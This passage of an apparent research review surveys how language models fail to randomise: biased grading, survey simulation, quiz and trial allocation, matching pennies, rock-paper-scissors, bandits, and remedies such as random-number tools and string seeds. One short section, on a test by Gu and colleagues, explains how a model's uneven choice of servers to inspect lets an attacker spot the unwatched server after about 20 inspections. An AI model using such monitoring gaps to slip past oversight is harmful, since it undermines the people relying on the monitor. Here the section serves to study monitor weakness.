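A model's grades also depend on what it has already graded, but it is less clear that models tend to follow a high mark with a low one, or vice versa. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that grades differed significantly depending on whether a model marked students' work in one long conversation or in separate ones. Alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order gave similar grades, but this doesn't rule out such reversals, because a model could follow high marks with low ones in either order.

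*Judged in Company* (2026) found that when a model grades items in a batch, its verdict on one item depends on the others. It also measured the effect of the neighbouring items' texts separately from that of the earlier verdicts, by replacing one and keeping the other. This method, which nobody can use on an asylum judge, could help distinguish between the gambler's fallacy and a contrast effect as explanations of the human results, since the first should depend on the earlier verdicts and the second on the texts.

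*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) proposes a statistical model in which each rating depends on earlier ratings. A negative coefficient for the previous rating would mean reversals like those of human judges, and a positive one would mean repetition. Foster's results give some reason to expect reversals, because most of the language models Foster tested alternated almost perfectly at even odds when they could see their earlier choices. But those models had no other basis for choosing, whereas a grader can base its rating on the work it is grading.

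### Condemning someone for using base rates

A model may also have to judge someone else's reasoning about probability. In 2019, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji reported that people use base rates themselves but condemn others who do the same. For example, suppose a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and there is a 70% chance that the man is the doctor. If doctors are ten times as likely as nurses to perform surgery, and the man has performed surgery, the chance that he is the doctor rises to 96%. If the woman has performed surgery instead, the chance that she is the doctor is only 81%.

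People's own estimates followed this logic closely. They then read about Person X, who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. They rated the statement as unfair, unjust, inaccurate and unintelligent.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old. In each of 840 conversations per model, the model first estimated the chance that someone was a pilot rather than a flight attendant, then rated Person X's statement about doctors. People's median ratings were between 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's median was 2 on all four qualities, and Claude's was 1.

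The charge of hypocrisy is weaker against the models than against people. When asked how many nurses perform surgery, the models almost always answered 0%. If that were true, anyone who had performed surgery would be a doctor, so the man and the woman would be equally likely to be doctors and Person X would be wrong. The models' low ratings for accuracy were therefore consistent with their own estimates.

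This defence doesn't work for other jobs. The models also rated Person X harshly for saying that a man who had poured concrete was more likely to be a construction worker than a woman who had. Plenty of people pour concrete without doing it for a living, so the base rate matters. Human ratings of this statement weren't significantly below the middle of the scale. The models' ratings showed the human reaction in a stronger form, even in this case, where people hardly show it. Such a model, used as a judge, could mark down a correct answer to a probability question because it sounded prejudiced.

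### Survey respondents who always agree with themselves

Some researchers use models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask a question, repeat this with other descriptions and count the answers. Jang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with a five-point answer scale. They used 100 descriptions, each giving a person's race, sex, age, education, income and political party.

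To see how much the answers varied, they asked five of these simulated people 20 of the questions, 50 times each. In 57% of the 100 combinations of person and question, all 50 answers were the same. A real person would also tend to repeat an answer, but each description fits many people, who disagree with one another. If 60% of them would agree with a statement and the model always answers "agree", its answers leave out the views of the other 40%.

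On average, 46% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real survey results. For a random sample of 100 real people, the average would be about 8% at most. Matching the descriptions to the people who had answered each question made no significant difference. The error fell to 22% when the researchers instead asked GPT-4o once per question what share of people would give each answer, without describing anyone. Even on the 25 questions where these estimates were worst, their error was 34%, compared with 49% for the simulated respondents.

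Some studies still need individual answers, because estimated shares don't show, for example, whether the people who agree with one statement also agree with another. For these studies, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the description from call to call. This reduced the error from 46% to 36%. It also brought the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones, so the extra variety wasn't just noise.

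### Quiz answers and coats

Models also struggle to follow stated proportions while writing something else. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* asked six models to write 1,000 medical quiz questions each, in independent calls, with the correct answers spread evenly over positions A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and only 4.5% at A, while GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D. On a 20-question quiz written by GPT-OSS-120B, a student who always chose C would get about 11 right, compared with five if the answers were evenly spread.

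The same six models also each wrote 1,000 descriptions of a person in a coat, for use with an image generator. The prompt gave US census figures for gender and ethnicity, a bell curve for height and equal odds for seven coat colours. The table shows some of the results as percentages, except for the last row, which gives the standard deviation of height.

| | Target | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | GPT-OSS |
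|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 49.5 | 75.0 | 60.4 | 29.3 | 31.7 | 2.8 | 21.3 |
| Hispanic | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 27.1 | 6.5 | 42.9 | 10.3 |
| Asian | 6.5 | 33.5 | 28.5 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 4.7 | 29.1 |
| Green coat | 14.3 | 54 | 28 | 28 | 96 | 55 | 29 |
| Spread of height (cm) | 10.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

GPT-4o described too many men and Llama 4 almost none, so no single stereotype explains these errors. The prompt may be partly responsible, because its example was a Hispanic woman in a blue coat. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people and almost no blue coats, which looks like another case of avoiding repeats. Llama 4 erred toward the example, describing almost only women and twice the target share of Hispanic people.

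The models did no better when asked for one attribute at a time. For gender, the target was 50.5% women, but four of the five models described women 97% to 100% of the time. This resembles the abrupt switch that Yang and Zhang found just above 50%. The fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, described women 48% of the time, the only pass in 20 such tests.

### Guessing the next patient's treatment

A clinical trial needs unpredictable assignments, or the person who recruits patients can influence which group they join. Models also alternate between groups too often when they assign patients, at rates of up to .80. At that rate, a recruiter who knows the last assignment and always expects the opposite will be right 80% of the time, or about 15 times out of 19 in a trial with 20 patients. With fair coin flips, no guessing method would be right more than half the time on average.

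Suppose a recruiter who wants the treatment to succeed enrols a healthier patient whenever the next assignment seems likely to be the treatment, and a sicker one otherwise. Healthier patients would then make up about 80% of the treatment group but only 20% of the control group, so a useless treatment would appear to work. Comparing group sizes wouldn't reveal the problem, because frequent switching keeps the groups nearly equal. Hiding earlier assignments from the recruiter would help only while they stayed hidden.

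### Are human-like errors useful for simulating people?

Errors that ruin a clinical trial could help in a simulation of human behaviour. Van Koevering and Kleinberg point out that models with human biases might be useful for simulating human thinking, while more random models would not. For example, a psychologist could try out an experiment on a model before paying participants, but a model that produced perfect coin flips would be a poor substitute for them.

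This only works if the models make human errors to about the same extent as people, and most of the tested models exaggerate them. They alternate more than people in a series of flips and can be more one-sided on single flips. Llama 3 answered heads in all 660 single flips at temperatures up to 1, while about 80% of people start with heads.

The Qwen model came much closer, with 74% to 81% heads depending on the temperature. But naming tails first made Qwen more likely to begin a series with heads, whereas it makes people less likely to. Using Qwen to predict how the new wording affects people would therefore have given the wrong direction.

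Researchers can't correct the results by scaling every error down by the same factor, because some of the models' errors are the opposite of people's. In Harrison's experiment, GPT-3.5 counted up or down too rarely, whereas people do so too often. Most models also almost never pick the less likely of two options, which people pick too often.

Scaling also can't restore the differences between individuals. A minority of people repeat too often when they imitate a coin, but even many copies of a model that always alternates would include none that do this. Models are safer stand-ins for people where only the direction of an error matters and someone has already checked it against people. For instance, a teacher could use a model's coin flips as fakes for students to detect, because students could still recognize them by their lack of long runs.

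## Can a model carry out a strategy that depends on chance?

Most models can't do this reliably on their own. Some choose the wrong odds, often for the same reasons as people, and most fail to follow the right odds even after working them out. Access to random numbers helps a model follow the odds it has chosen, but it doesn't correct wrong odds, and it doesn't help if the model doesn't use the numbers.

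### Why a predictable player loses

Suppose two people play matching pennies for a dollar a round, and the player who wants the coins to match chooses heads with probability p greater than one half. An opponent who knows this should always choose tails, which wins with probability p and loses with probability 1 − p, for an average profit of 2p − 1 dollars a round. The player can prevent this profit only by choosing heads with probability one half. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Randomness* that GPT-4o chose heads in 81% of games, so this opponent would win an average of 62 cents a round from it.

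A mixed strategy assigns each action a probability and leaves the choice to chance. Playing two actions equally often protects a player only if the opponent can't predict the next choice, so strictly alternating between them gives no protection.

In many games, a player should choose some actions more often than others. A player who mixes two actions in a Nash equilibrium must earn the same from both on average, or the player would do better by always choosing the more profitable one. Each player's odds therefore have to make the *opponent's* actions equally profitable, so those odds depend on the opponent's prizes.

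A model can fail at a strategy that depends on chance either by choosing the wrong odds (a failure of strategy) or by not following the right ones (a failure of sampling). Both failures can produce the same record of choices, so researchers need experiments that separate them.

### A prize that should make no difference

Foster used a version of matching pennies from a 2001 experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to avoid a match. The table shows the prizes when the basic prize is $10.

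| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $10 × k, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

The multiplier k was 2, 4 or 8, so Row's largest prize was $20, $40 or $80. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column's average earnings in dollars are

Left: 10p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 10p

Right: 20p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 10p

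These are equal when p is one half. The calculation doesn't include k, which affects only Row's prizes, so Row should play Top half the time even when the prize for it is $80.

If Column plays Left with probability q, Row's average earnings are

Top: 10kq + 10(1 − q)

Bottom: 10q + 20(1 − q)

These are equal when kq = 1, so Column should play Left with probability 1/k. A larger prize makes Top more tempting, so Column has to play Left less often to offset this.

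Foster's six models played both roles, each time in a new conversation. The prompt listed the prizes, replaced the names of the actions with letters and described a single game against "another participant". It didn't mention odds or randomness. When they reasoned before answering, all six models varied their choices as Row in response to their own prize. At k = 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, compared with 96% of Goeree and Holt's human subjects.

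This is a close match in both direction and size, and the models' explanations suggest why. In five of the six replies Foster read from Qwen3.8 as Row, the model treated Column's two actions as equally likely. If they were, Top would earn (80 + 10)/2 = $45 on average and Bottom only $15. But they aren't equally likely, because Column can also see the $80 prize and will avoid Left.

The match depends on reasoning, however. When the models answered immediately, Gemma 4 still chose Top 97% of the time at k = 8, but Qwen3.8 did so only 65% of the time and Nemotron 55%. For those two models, the human-like result seems to come mainly from reasoning rather than an immediate preference for the bigger prize.

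A model's training data might also include accounts of the original experiment. In games with a basic prize of $100, Gemini 3.8 Flash named Goeree or Holt in 42% of its replies as Row at k = 4. But it chose Top only 64% of the time in that version, while the other five models did so at least 97% of the time. Recognising the experiment therefore doesn't seem to have made it copy the human subjects.

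Always choosing Top is risky. At k = 8, Row would earn $18.75 on average in equilibrium, but only $10 against a Column player who expected Top and therefore always played Right. Top isn't necessarily a bad choice against a stranger, though, because it pays more than Bottom whenever Column plays Left more than one eighth of the time, as four of the six models did. Against Nemotron, which played Left 47% of the time, Top would earn about $43 and Bottom about $15. Against Gemini, which never played Left at k = 8, Top would earn $10 and Bottom $20.

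Gemini's replies were inconsistent. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile, but as Column, it predicted that Row would try for the large prize, and played Right.

### An even split made of fixed choices

At k = 2, all six models playing as Row nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, and the other five did so in at least 96% of theirs. Foster listed Top first in half of the prompts, so every model chose Top about half the time, as it would in equilibrium, and Gemma 4 chose it exactly 50% of the time. An opponent who knew the order of the list could have predicted nearly every choice and earned $20 a game instead of the equilibrium $15.

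Nemotron's 47% for Left has the same explanation, since the model chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of its replies as Column. People's averages can mislead in a similar way. According to Foster, groups in laboratory games often come close to the equilibrium odds although the individuals don't. Tennis players and penalty takers, who play such games often and for high stakes, come closer than individuals in the laboratory.

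Models often worked out the right odds in their reasoning. In all 28 replies that Foster read, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 calculated the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. Yang and Zhang had also found that models in a similar game derived the right mix of actions but didn't carry it out.

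There is some logic in this, because both actions earn the same if the opponent plays the equilibrium odds. In several replies, the model treated the choice as a tie and broke it by comparing the two players' combined earnings. That is hard to call irrational in a single game against a stranger. But a company may send the same prompt to the same model thousands of times, and then an opponent can learn from one game what the model will do in the next. When Gemma 4 played Row, two separate replies to the same prompt gave the same action at least 99% of the time, compared with 50% in equilibrium.

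Sometimes the variation between replies was useful. As Column, Gemma 4 played Left 15% of the time at k = 8, close to the correct 12.5%, and the order of the options made little difference. Its replies differed because they used different arguments, such as the larger equilibrium weight of Right or the players' combined earnings. Against an opponent, this kind of unpredictability works as well as drawing a random number. But nothing in the process keeps the odds near the right value, and at k = 4 Gemma 4 played Left 16% of the time instead of 25%.

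### When random numbers are optional

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. For example, a model could play Top half the time by choosing it whenever the number was below 0.5. Under the prompt, the models could decide whether and how to use the tool. The table shows the results for Row at k = 8. It also shows the extra profit an opponent could make, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium earnings, averaged across all versions of the game and both roles.

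| | Used the tool | Top, without tool | Top, with tool | Opponent's gain, without tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 95% | 55% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 98% | 58% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Nemotron | 92% | 97% | 53% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 55% | 99% | 74% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 99% | 78% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 1% | 99.7% | 99% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

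Foster estimated these gains by choosing the opponent's best action using half of a model's replies to each prompt, then calculating what that action would earn against the other half. With the tool, only the gains against Haiku and Luna were statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the gain against Luna was nearly the same as the gain against Qwen3.8, and Foster collected four times as many replies from Qwen3.8, so a larger sample might show that Luna is exploitable too.

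Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of its decisions at k = 2, but in only 7% at k = 4 and 8. It could evidently randomise, and it used the tool whenever the prompt stated the odds. When the prize was large, it usually argued for one action instead of drawing a random number. This is a failure of strategy that better random numbers wouldn't fix.

Nemotron's choices were unpredictable from one game to the next, but its odds were wrong when it played as Column. It used the tool in most decisions and, as Row, played Top almost exactly half the time. As Column at k = 8, however, it played Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. An opponent who always played Top would earn about $31 a game, compared with $18.75 in equilibrium.

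People also sometimes choose to leave a decision to chance. Foster cites an experiment in which 29% of participants paid a small fee at least once to have a simulated coin flip determine which of two lotteries they got.

The 2025 paper *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* also tested the decision to randomise separately from the ability to do it. It used a game based on an old Chinese story about a horse race, in which the best strategy is to put the horses in a completely random order. Stronger models randomised more when the prompt described this strategy as the equilibrium, but the results varied across models and with changes to the prompt.

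### Choosing which server to inspect

In the server test by Gu and colleagues, described earlier, the prompt gives the correct odds, so the model doesn't have to work out a strategy. Any error must come from sampling.

If the model inspects its least-watched server with probability m, an attack on that server succeeds with probability 1 − m. The four inspection probabilities add up to 1, so m can't be more than one quarter. If the model inspects some servers more often than others, m falls below one quarter and the attack is more likely to succeed.

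At attack success rates of 96.6% to 99.9%, the three Gemini models would stop between one attack in 29 and one in 1,000, while a random choice would stop one in four.

An attacker wouldn't need to see many inspections to find the gap. If every server were equally likely to be inspected, 20 inspections would miss at least one server only about 1.3% of the time. Someone who watched Gemini 3.1 Pro make 20 inspections would almost certainly never see it choose server D, and could reasonably conclude that D was a safe target.

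### Rock-paper-scissors

The equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move one third of the time. Guo and colleagues asked 20 models from 2023 to 2025 to explain the equilibrium and then choose a move, in 100 separate games per model. All of them gave the right odds, but between 11% (GPT-4 Turbo) and 67% (Qwen 2.5 Max) of a model's choices would have had to change to match those odds. Choosing moves uniformly at random would miss by about 6% in 100 games. The worst possible result is 67%, which means playing the same move every time.

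Eleven of the 20 models preferred rock whatever order the prompt listed the moves in. People also favour rock slightly, and players often associate it with strength, an association the models could have learned from human writing. Word frequency can't explain the models' preference, because "paper" was the most common of the three words in every text collection Guo and colleagues checked. The order of the moves also had a large effect on some models. GPT-4o played rock in 43% of 1,000 games when the prompt listed the moves as rock, paper, scissors, and in 92% when it listed them as scissors, rock, paper.

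Replacing the moves' names with meaningless strings of letters removed any such associations, but the choices remained uneven. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 tended to choose the middle option, while o1 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to choose the first. With the ordinary names, GPT-4.5 tended to play the move that beats the first one listed, apparently because it treated the first move as the opponent's likely choice.

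Guo and colleagues also told models to play as a man or a woman. They concluded that the results mirrored human gender differences, but the match is only partial. In the survey they cite, men were more likely to choose rock and women were more likely to choose scissors. Most of the models chose rock more often when playing as men, but chose paper more often when playing as women.

A model that can't play unpredictably may still predict its opponents well. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people in games of 300 rounds against 15 bots. The simpler bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats their opponent's last one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against these bots, mostly because they found the patterns sooner,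 though people eventually won at a similar rate. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model did worse than people, and its results got worse as the games went on.

To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues searched for simple programs that predicted each player's moves. The best program for people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The best ones for Gemini also used the opponent's previous move, which reveals patterns that totals don't show. These programs are only hypotheses about how people and models play, but they fit the data much better than random play did.

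This skill makes predictable models more vulnerable, because a rival model could learn their habits. It also shows that a model can fail at sampling without being generally weak at strategy. Post-training may even improve strategy while making sampling worse, since West and Potts found that base models lost less heavily at rock-paper-scissors than their post-trained versions did against an opponent that knew each model's move probabilities.

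### Trying options that look worse

A player without an opponent may also need to vary its choices. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. It has to exploit the option that looks best while sometimes exploring others that may be better. *DORA Explorer* (2026) measures performance by regret, the average reward lost by not always choosing the best option. If one machine pays $1 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, each play on the second adds 10 cents of regret.

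An agent that explores too little can easily settle on the wrong machine. After one play on each, there is a .5 × .4 = 20% chance that the worse machine has paid and the better one hasn't. An agent that then stays with the machine that paid may never find out that the other is better. But an agent can explore without using chance, for example by trying each machine 20 times before choosing. Poor exploration is therefore mainly a failure of strategy, even if random choices are one way to avoid it.

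*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) compared people and models on two machines that paid equally often. People divided their plays almost evenly, 49% to 51%. The models nearly always began with the machine named first, and an early win made them more likely to stay with it. At temperature 0, Gemini 2.5 chose the first-named machine 61% of the time on average. The standard deviation between runs was 44 percentage points, compared with 18 for people. It would have been about 49 points if every run had used only one machine, so this average, too, combines runs that mostly stuck to one machine.

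Staying with one machine doesn't lower the expected reward when both are equally good. When one was clearly better, the models chose it at least 95% of the time at low temperatures but rarely checked the other again, which works well until the odds change. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that reasoning raised models' deliberate exploration of uncertain options to human levels when the rewards were stable, but models still explored less effectively than people when the rewards changed over time.

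Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured how well players gather evidence separately from how well they use it. Players had four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. They pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, and then guessed which was the 90% button. The best possible strategy succeeds 68% of the time. People succeeded 61% of the time, and the best models did about as well. With extended reasoning, several models drew conclusions from the evidence at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press. Reasoning reduced the losses from bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the losses from pressing the wrong buttons by only 3.0.

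The names of the options can also discourage exploration. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that models explored less when the names suggested which option was better. This improved results when the names were accurate and made results much worse when they were misleading. Familiar wording affects models' answers to probability puzzles in a similar way, and a person would probably also start with the option that sounded best.

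Models explore too little for different reasons. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a limited number of noisy simulated laboratory tests to find the best candidate. A high reading could come from a good candidate or from luck, so the models had to divide their tests between new candidates and promising old ones. Three used most of their tests to recheck old candidates, while one trusted single readings too much in one of the settings. The three retested too much because they had run short of new candidates worth trying. When the researchers gave them a list of untried candidates, they retested less, and two of them made much better final choices on real protein data.

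## What makes a model randomise correctly?

The most reliable remedy is a random number from outside the model. Models that could use a random number generator matched stated odds almost as closely as chance allows. Without one, some models come close by writing a string of characters and calculating a choice from it, but this works only if the strings vary enough from one call to the next.

### Drawing a number

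Foster offered the six models the same random number generator in the stated-odds task as in the games. To choose A with 30% probability, a model could draw a number and choose A if the number was below 0.3. Some of the models had often not used the generator in the games, but here they failed to use it in only 34 of 16,200 decisions. The table shows the average error over nine stated probabilities, in percentage points. The last column gives the error expected from perfect randomisation with the same number of replies.

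| | Without generator | With generator | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

At uneven odds, the models chose the less likely letter 2,522 times, close to the expected 2,496 and far more than the 52 times they did so without the generator. A model could request up to four numbers per decision, so it could have drawn again to get a different result, but the totals suggest that this rarely happened.

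### When code keeps returning the same number

Many models can write and run code to make random choices, but the code can produce the same choice every time. Most programs calculate a random-looking series of numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same series. In the programming language Python, the standard generator begins with 0.639 whenever the seed is 42. If a model's code set that seed in every call and chose A when the first number was below 0.7, it would always choose A.

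Gu and colleagues found a less visible version of this problem when they let Gemini models write and run Python code to pick a random digit. The code was usually correct and set no seed, yet separate calls kept producing the same results. The researchers suspect that the environment running the code set the same seed each time it started.

Telling the models to use the current time as the seed solved the problem for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the line of code that sets the seed. Even with that line, calls made at almost the same moment could favour certain digits. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a random number generator that continues the same sequence from one call to the next.

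### Starting from a supplied number

A model without tools can use a random number that the user's software puts in the prompt. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the prompt gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.6394 and a list of seven colours. The model multiplied 0.6394 by 7 to get 4.48, rounded down to 4, and counted from zero to reach the fifth colour, purple. This step needs arithmetic but no randomness, because the same number should always give the same colour.

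The Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a chi-square test when they converted supplied numbers into digits. The four that passed had the same p-value, .23, presumably because they received the same numbers and converted nearly all of them correctly. Converting to a bell curve is harder, and only models with at least 8 billion parameters passed that test.

Models can also work through a pseudo-random algorithm in their reasoning. A toy version multiplies the seed by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. A seed of 7 gives 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. Repeating the steps with 6 gives 33, which leaves 1. Dividing each remainder by 16 gives a number between 0 and 1, in this case .375 and .0625.

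Gu and colleagues gave models a seed and the code for a real random number generator, but no way to run the code. Qwen3-8B produced the correct digit 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%, but Qwen3-1.7B only 21.3%. To sample from a bell curve, the algorithm uses two random numbers, and models made mistakes when multiplying the large numbers involved in computing the second.

This method uses a lot of computation for each choice, and someone still has to supply a new seed every time. When Gu and colleagues let the models choose their own seeds, the models favoured certain seeds, which biased the results again.

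### Turning a string into a choice

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) prompt the model to write a complicated random string and then calculate its choice from the whole string, so it needs no outside source of randomness. The models usually work out the method of calculation themselves.

Suppose a model has to answer heads with 30% probability and tails with 70%, and writes the string k7Qz. Computers store each character as a number, and these four are 107, 55, 81 and 122. They add up to 365, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 10. If remainders of 0, 1 and 2 mean heads and the other seven mean tails, the answer is tails. If the third character had been X (88), the total would have been 372, which leaves a remainder of 2, and the answer would have been heads.

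The randomness comes from the ordinary draws that select each token. When a model answers directly, one of these draws must have exactly the right odds, whereas a string combines many draws, none of which has to be fair.

For example, suppose the model needs a fair coin, uses heads for an even total and tails for an odd one, and writes characters whose codes are odd 70% of the time. With one character, tails comes up 70% of the time. With two, the total is odd only if exactly one code is odd, which happens 2 × .7 × .3 = 42% of the time. With *n* independent characters, the probability of tails is

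½ − ½ × (−.4)ⁿ

With ten characters, this is within 0.01 percentage points of 50%. Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for remainders in general. They also prove one for a different calculation, which works even if each character partly depends on those before it.

Five models from 2024 and 2025 made the 30/70 choice in ten runs of 100 calls each. When the models answered directly, the share of heads missed its target by 26 to 30 percentage points on average, because they nearly always chose tails. With string seeds, the error fell to 4.3 points for DeepSeek-R1, 4.5 for QwQ-32B, 6.2 for DeepSeek-V3, 10.8 for GPT-4o and 13.1 for o4-mini. A real random number generator missed by 4.0 points.

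A model can get the calculation itself wrong. With nine options, DeepSeek-R1's error fell from 45 points for eight-character strings to 14 for strings of about 24 characters, then rose to 26 for strings of over 100. The researchers attribute this rise to arithmetic mistakes. Two small Qwen3 models simulated fair coin flips less accurately with string seeds than when they answered directly.

Longer reasoning made Qwen3.8's direct choices more one-sided in Foster's test, but it made another model's random whole numbers more even. The results are compatible because the second model used its reasoning to write a string and calculate from it, rather than to argue for an answer.

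### When the strings are predictable

No calculation can add randomness that the string lacks. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) report in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began strings with K7mP9xQ2. The codes of these eight characters add up to 627, which leaves a remainder of 7, meaning tails in the 30/70 example. If a model wrote exactly this string in 40% of its calls and unpredictable ones in the rest, heads would come up in only .6 × .3 = 18% of calls instead of 30%.

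A model can also fail to use all the randomness in a string. Misaki and Akiba found that in 1,000 coin flips by QwQ-32B, 947 of the strings began with 7. This wouldn't matter if the model used the whole string, but in 50 replies it used only the first character. In 45 of those replies the string began with 7, and these produced 43 tails and 2 heads. A fair split would have been about 22 of each, so this shortcut moved the overall result by about two percentage points.

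Favouring some characters is less serious than repeating whole strings. As the example of odd and even codes shows, a long string of unevenly chosen characters can still give a nearly fair result if the characters are independent. Guo and colleagues collected 16,000 characters from each of six models and found that none used the 95 available characters evenly. Kimi-K2.5 used only 29.

### Comparing two strings

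Guo and colleagues' own method, dual-seed comparison, is meant to cancel out a model's favourite characters. With short strings and the same 30/70 choice, it works like this:

1. The model writes two strings, such as 7zkQ and b3Xm.
2. It shuffles each string separately, which might give k7Qz and m3Xb.
3. It compares the codes at each position and writes 1 if the first string's code is larger and 0 otherwise. Here the pairs are 107 and 109, 55 and 51, 81 and 88, and 122 and 98, so the result is 0101.
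4. It reads 0101 as a binary number, 5, and divides by the 16 possible values to get .3125.
5. It answers heads if this number is below .3 and tails otherwise, so the answer is tails.

The real method uses strings of 16 characters, which allows 65,536 values instead of 16.

If the two characters in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the larger code, however uneven the distribution is. The only bias then comes from ties, which count as 0. If a tie has probability *γ*, a 1 has probability (1 − *γ*)/2. A model that used 29 characters equally often would tie in one of 29 comparisons on average and write a 1 about 48.3% of the time.

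This argument fails if the second string depends on the first, which is a risk because the model writes both in one reply. Shuffling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to produce numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest gap between the actual and expected shares was 34 percentage points with the original strings, 14 with shuffled ones and 5.5 with strings from a real generator. A program did the later steps in all three cases, so the strings caused the difference.

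The method had a smaller gap than both string seeds and direct requests in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. The comparison with string seeds is somewhat unfair, because Misaki and Akiba designed string seeds mainly for choices among listed options, and Guo and colleagues limited the strings to 16 characters.

A simplified version also worked on choices among listed options. When Qwen3.5-9B was told to spread the correct answers to medical quiz questions evenly, it put 64% of them at C. With string seeds, it put 38% there, and with dual seeds, each position received between 24% and 26%. Descriptions of people improved less. The share of men was close to its target, but 46% of the people were white, compared with a target of 57.5%.

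The models' arithmetic hardly mattered. MiniMax-M2.5 got the whole row of comparisons right in at most 24% of trials, but for most distributions its mistakes barely changed the overall results. Mistakes don't change the odds if they don't favour any answer.

Guo and colleagues warn against using the method for passwords or anything else that needs to be secure, because someone who knows the prompt may be able to predict the strings.

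### Accepting or rejecting a proposal

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) tested a version of verbalized rejection sampling in which a program proposes 0 or 1 with equal odds and the model decides whether to accept the proposal. If the model rejects it, the program makes a new one.

The model should accept a proposal *x* with probability

P(*x*) / (M × Q(*x*))

where P is the target probability, Q is the probability that the program proposes *x*, and M is the largest value of P/Q. If the target is 30% for 1 and 70% for 0, the two ratios are .3/.5 = 0.6 and .7/.5 = 1.4, so M is 1.4. The model should accept every 0, and accept a 1 with probability .6/1.4, or 43%. Out of 100 proposals of each, it would keep 100 zeros and about 43 ones, and 43 is 30% of 143.

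Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target probabilities with 100 accepted values for each. Llama 3.1 70B's average error fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. Perfect randomisation would have given an error of about 3 points. The error also fell for the three other models.

The improvement is puzzling because accepting a 1 with 43% probability is the kind of choice models get wrong. The model also usually miscalculated the 43%, because it tended to leave out M. When the researchers told it how to include M, the results got slightly worse. They credit most of the improvement to the procedure itself, which never requires a random decision about the likelier value and gets part of its randomness from the program.

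Rejection sampling would help even a model that always picks the more probable option, as most of Foster's models did when they reasoned. For a target of 40%, the correct acceptance probability for a 1 is .4/.6, or 67%, so this model would accept every proposal and return 1 half the time. Its error would be 10 points instead of 40. For a target of 30%, it would reject every 1, and its error would still be 30 points. Averaged over all targets, its error would still be about 14 points, down from 25, so rejection sampling may be a poor choice for such models.

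### Training on whole distributions

Training could make these procedures unnecessary. Rewarding single answers pushes a model towards the likelier option, but training it on examples in the right proportions doesn't. If 70% of the examples answer A and 30% answer B, and the model gives A a probability of *p*, its average penalty in ordinary text prediction is

−.7 ln *p* − .3 ln(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* is exactly .7. In *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, training on whole distributions greatly reduced the error.

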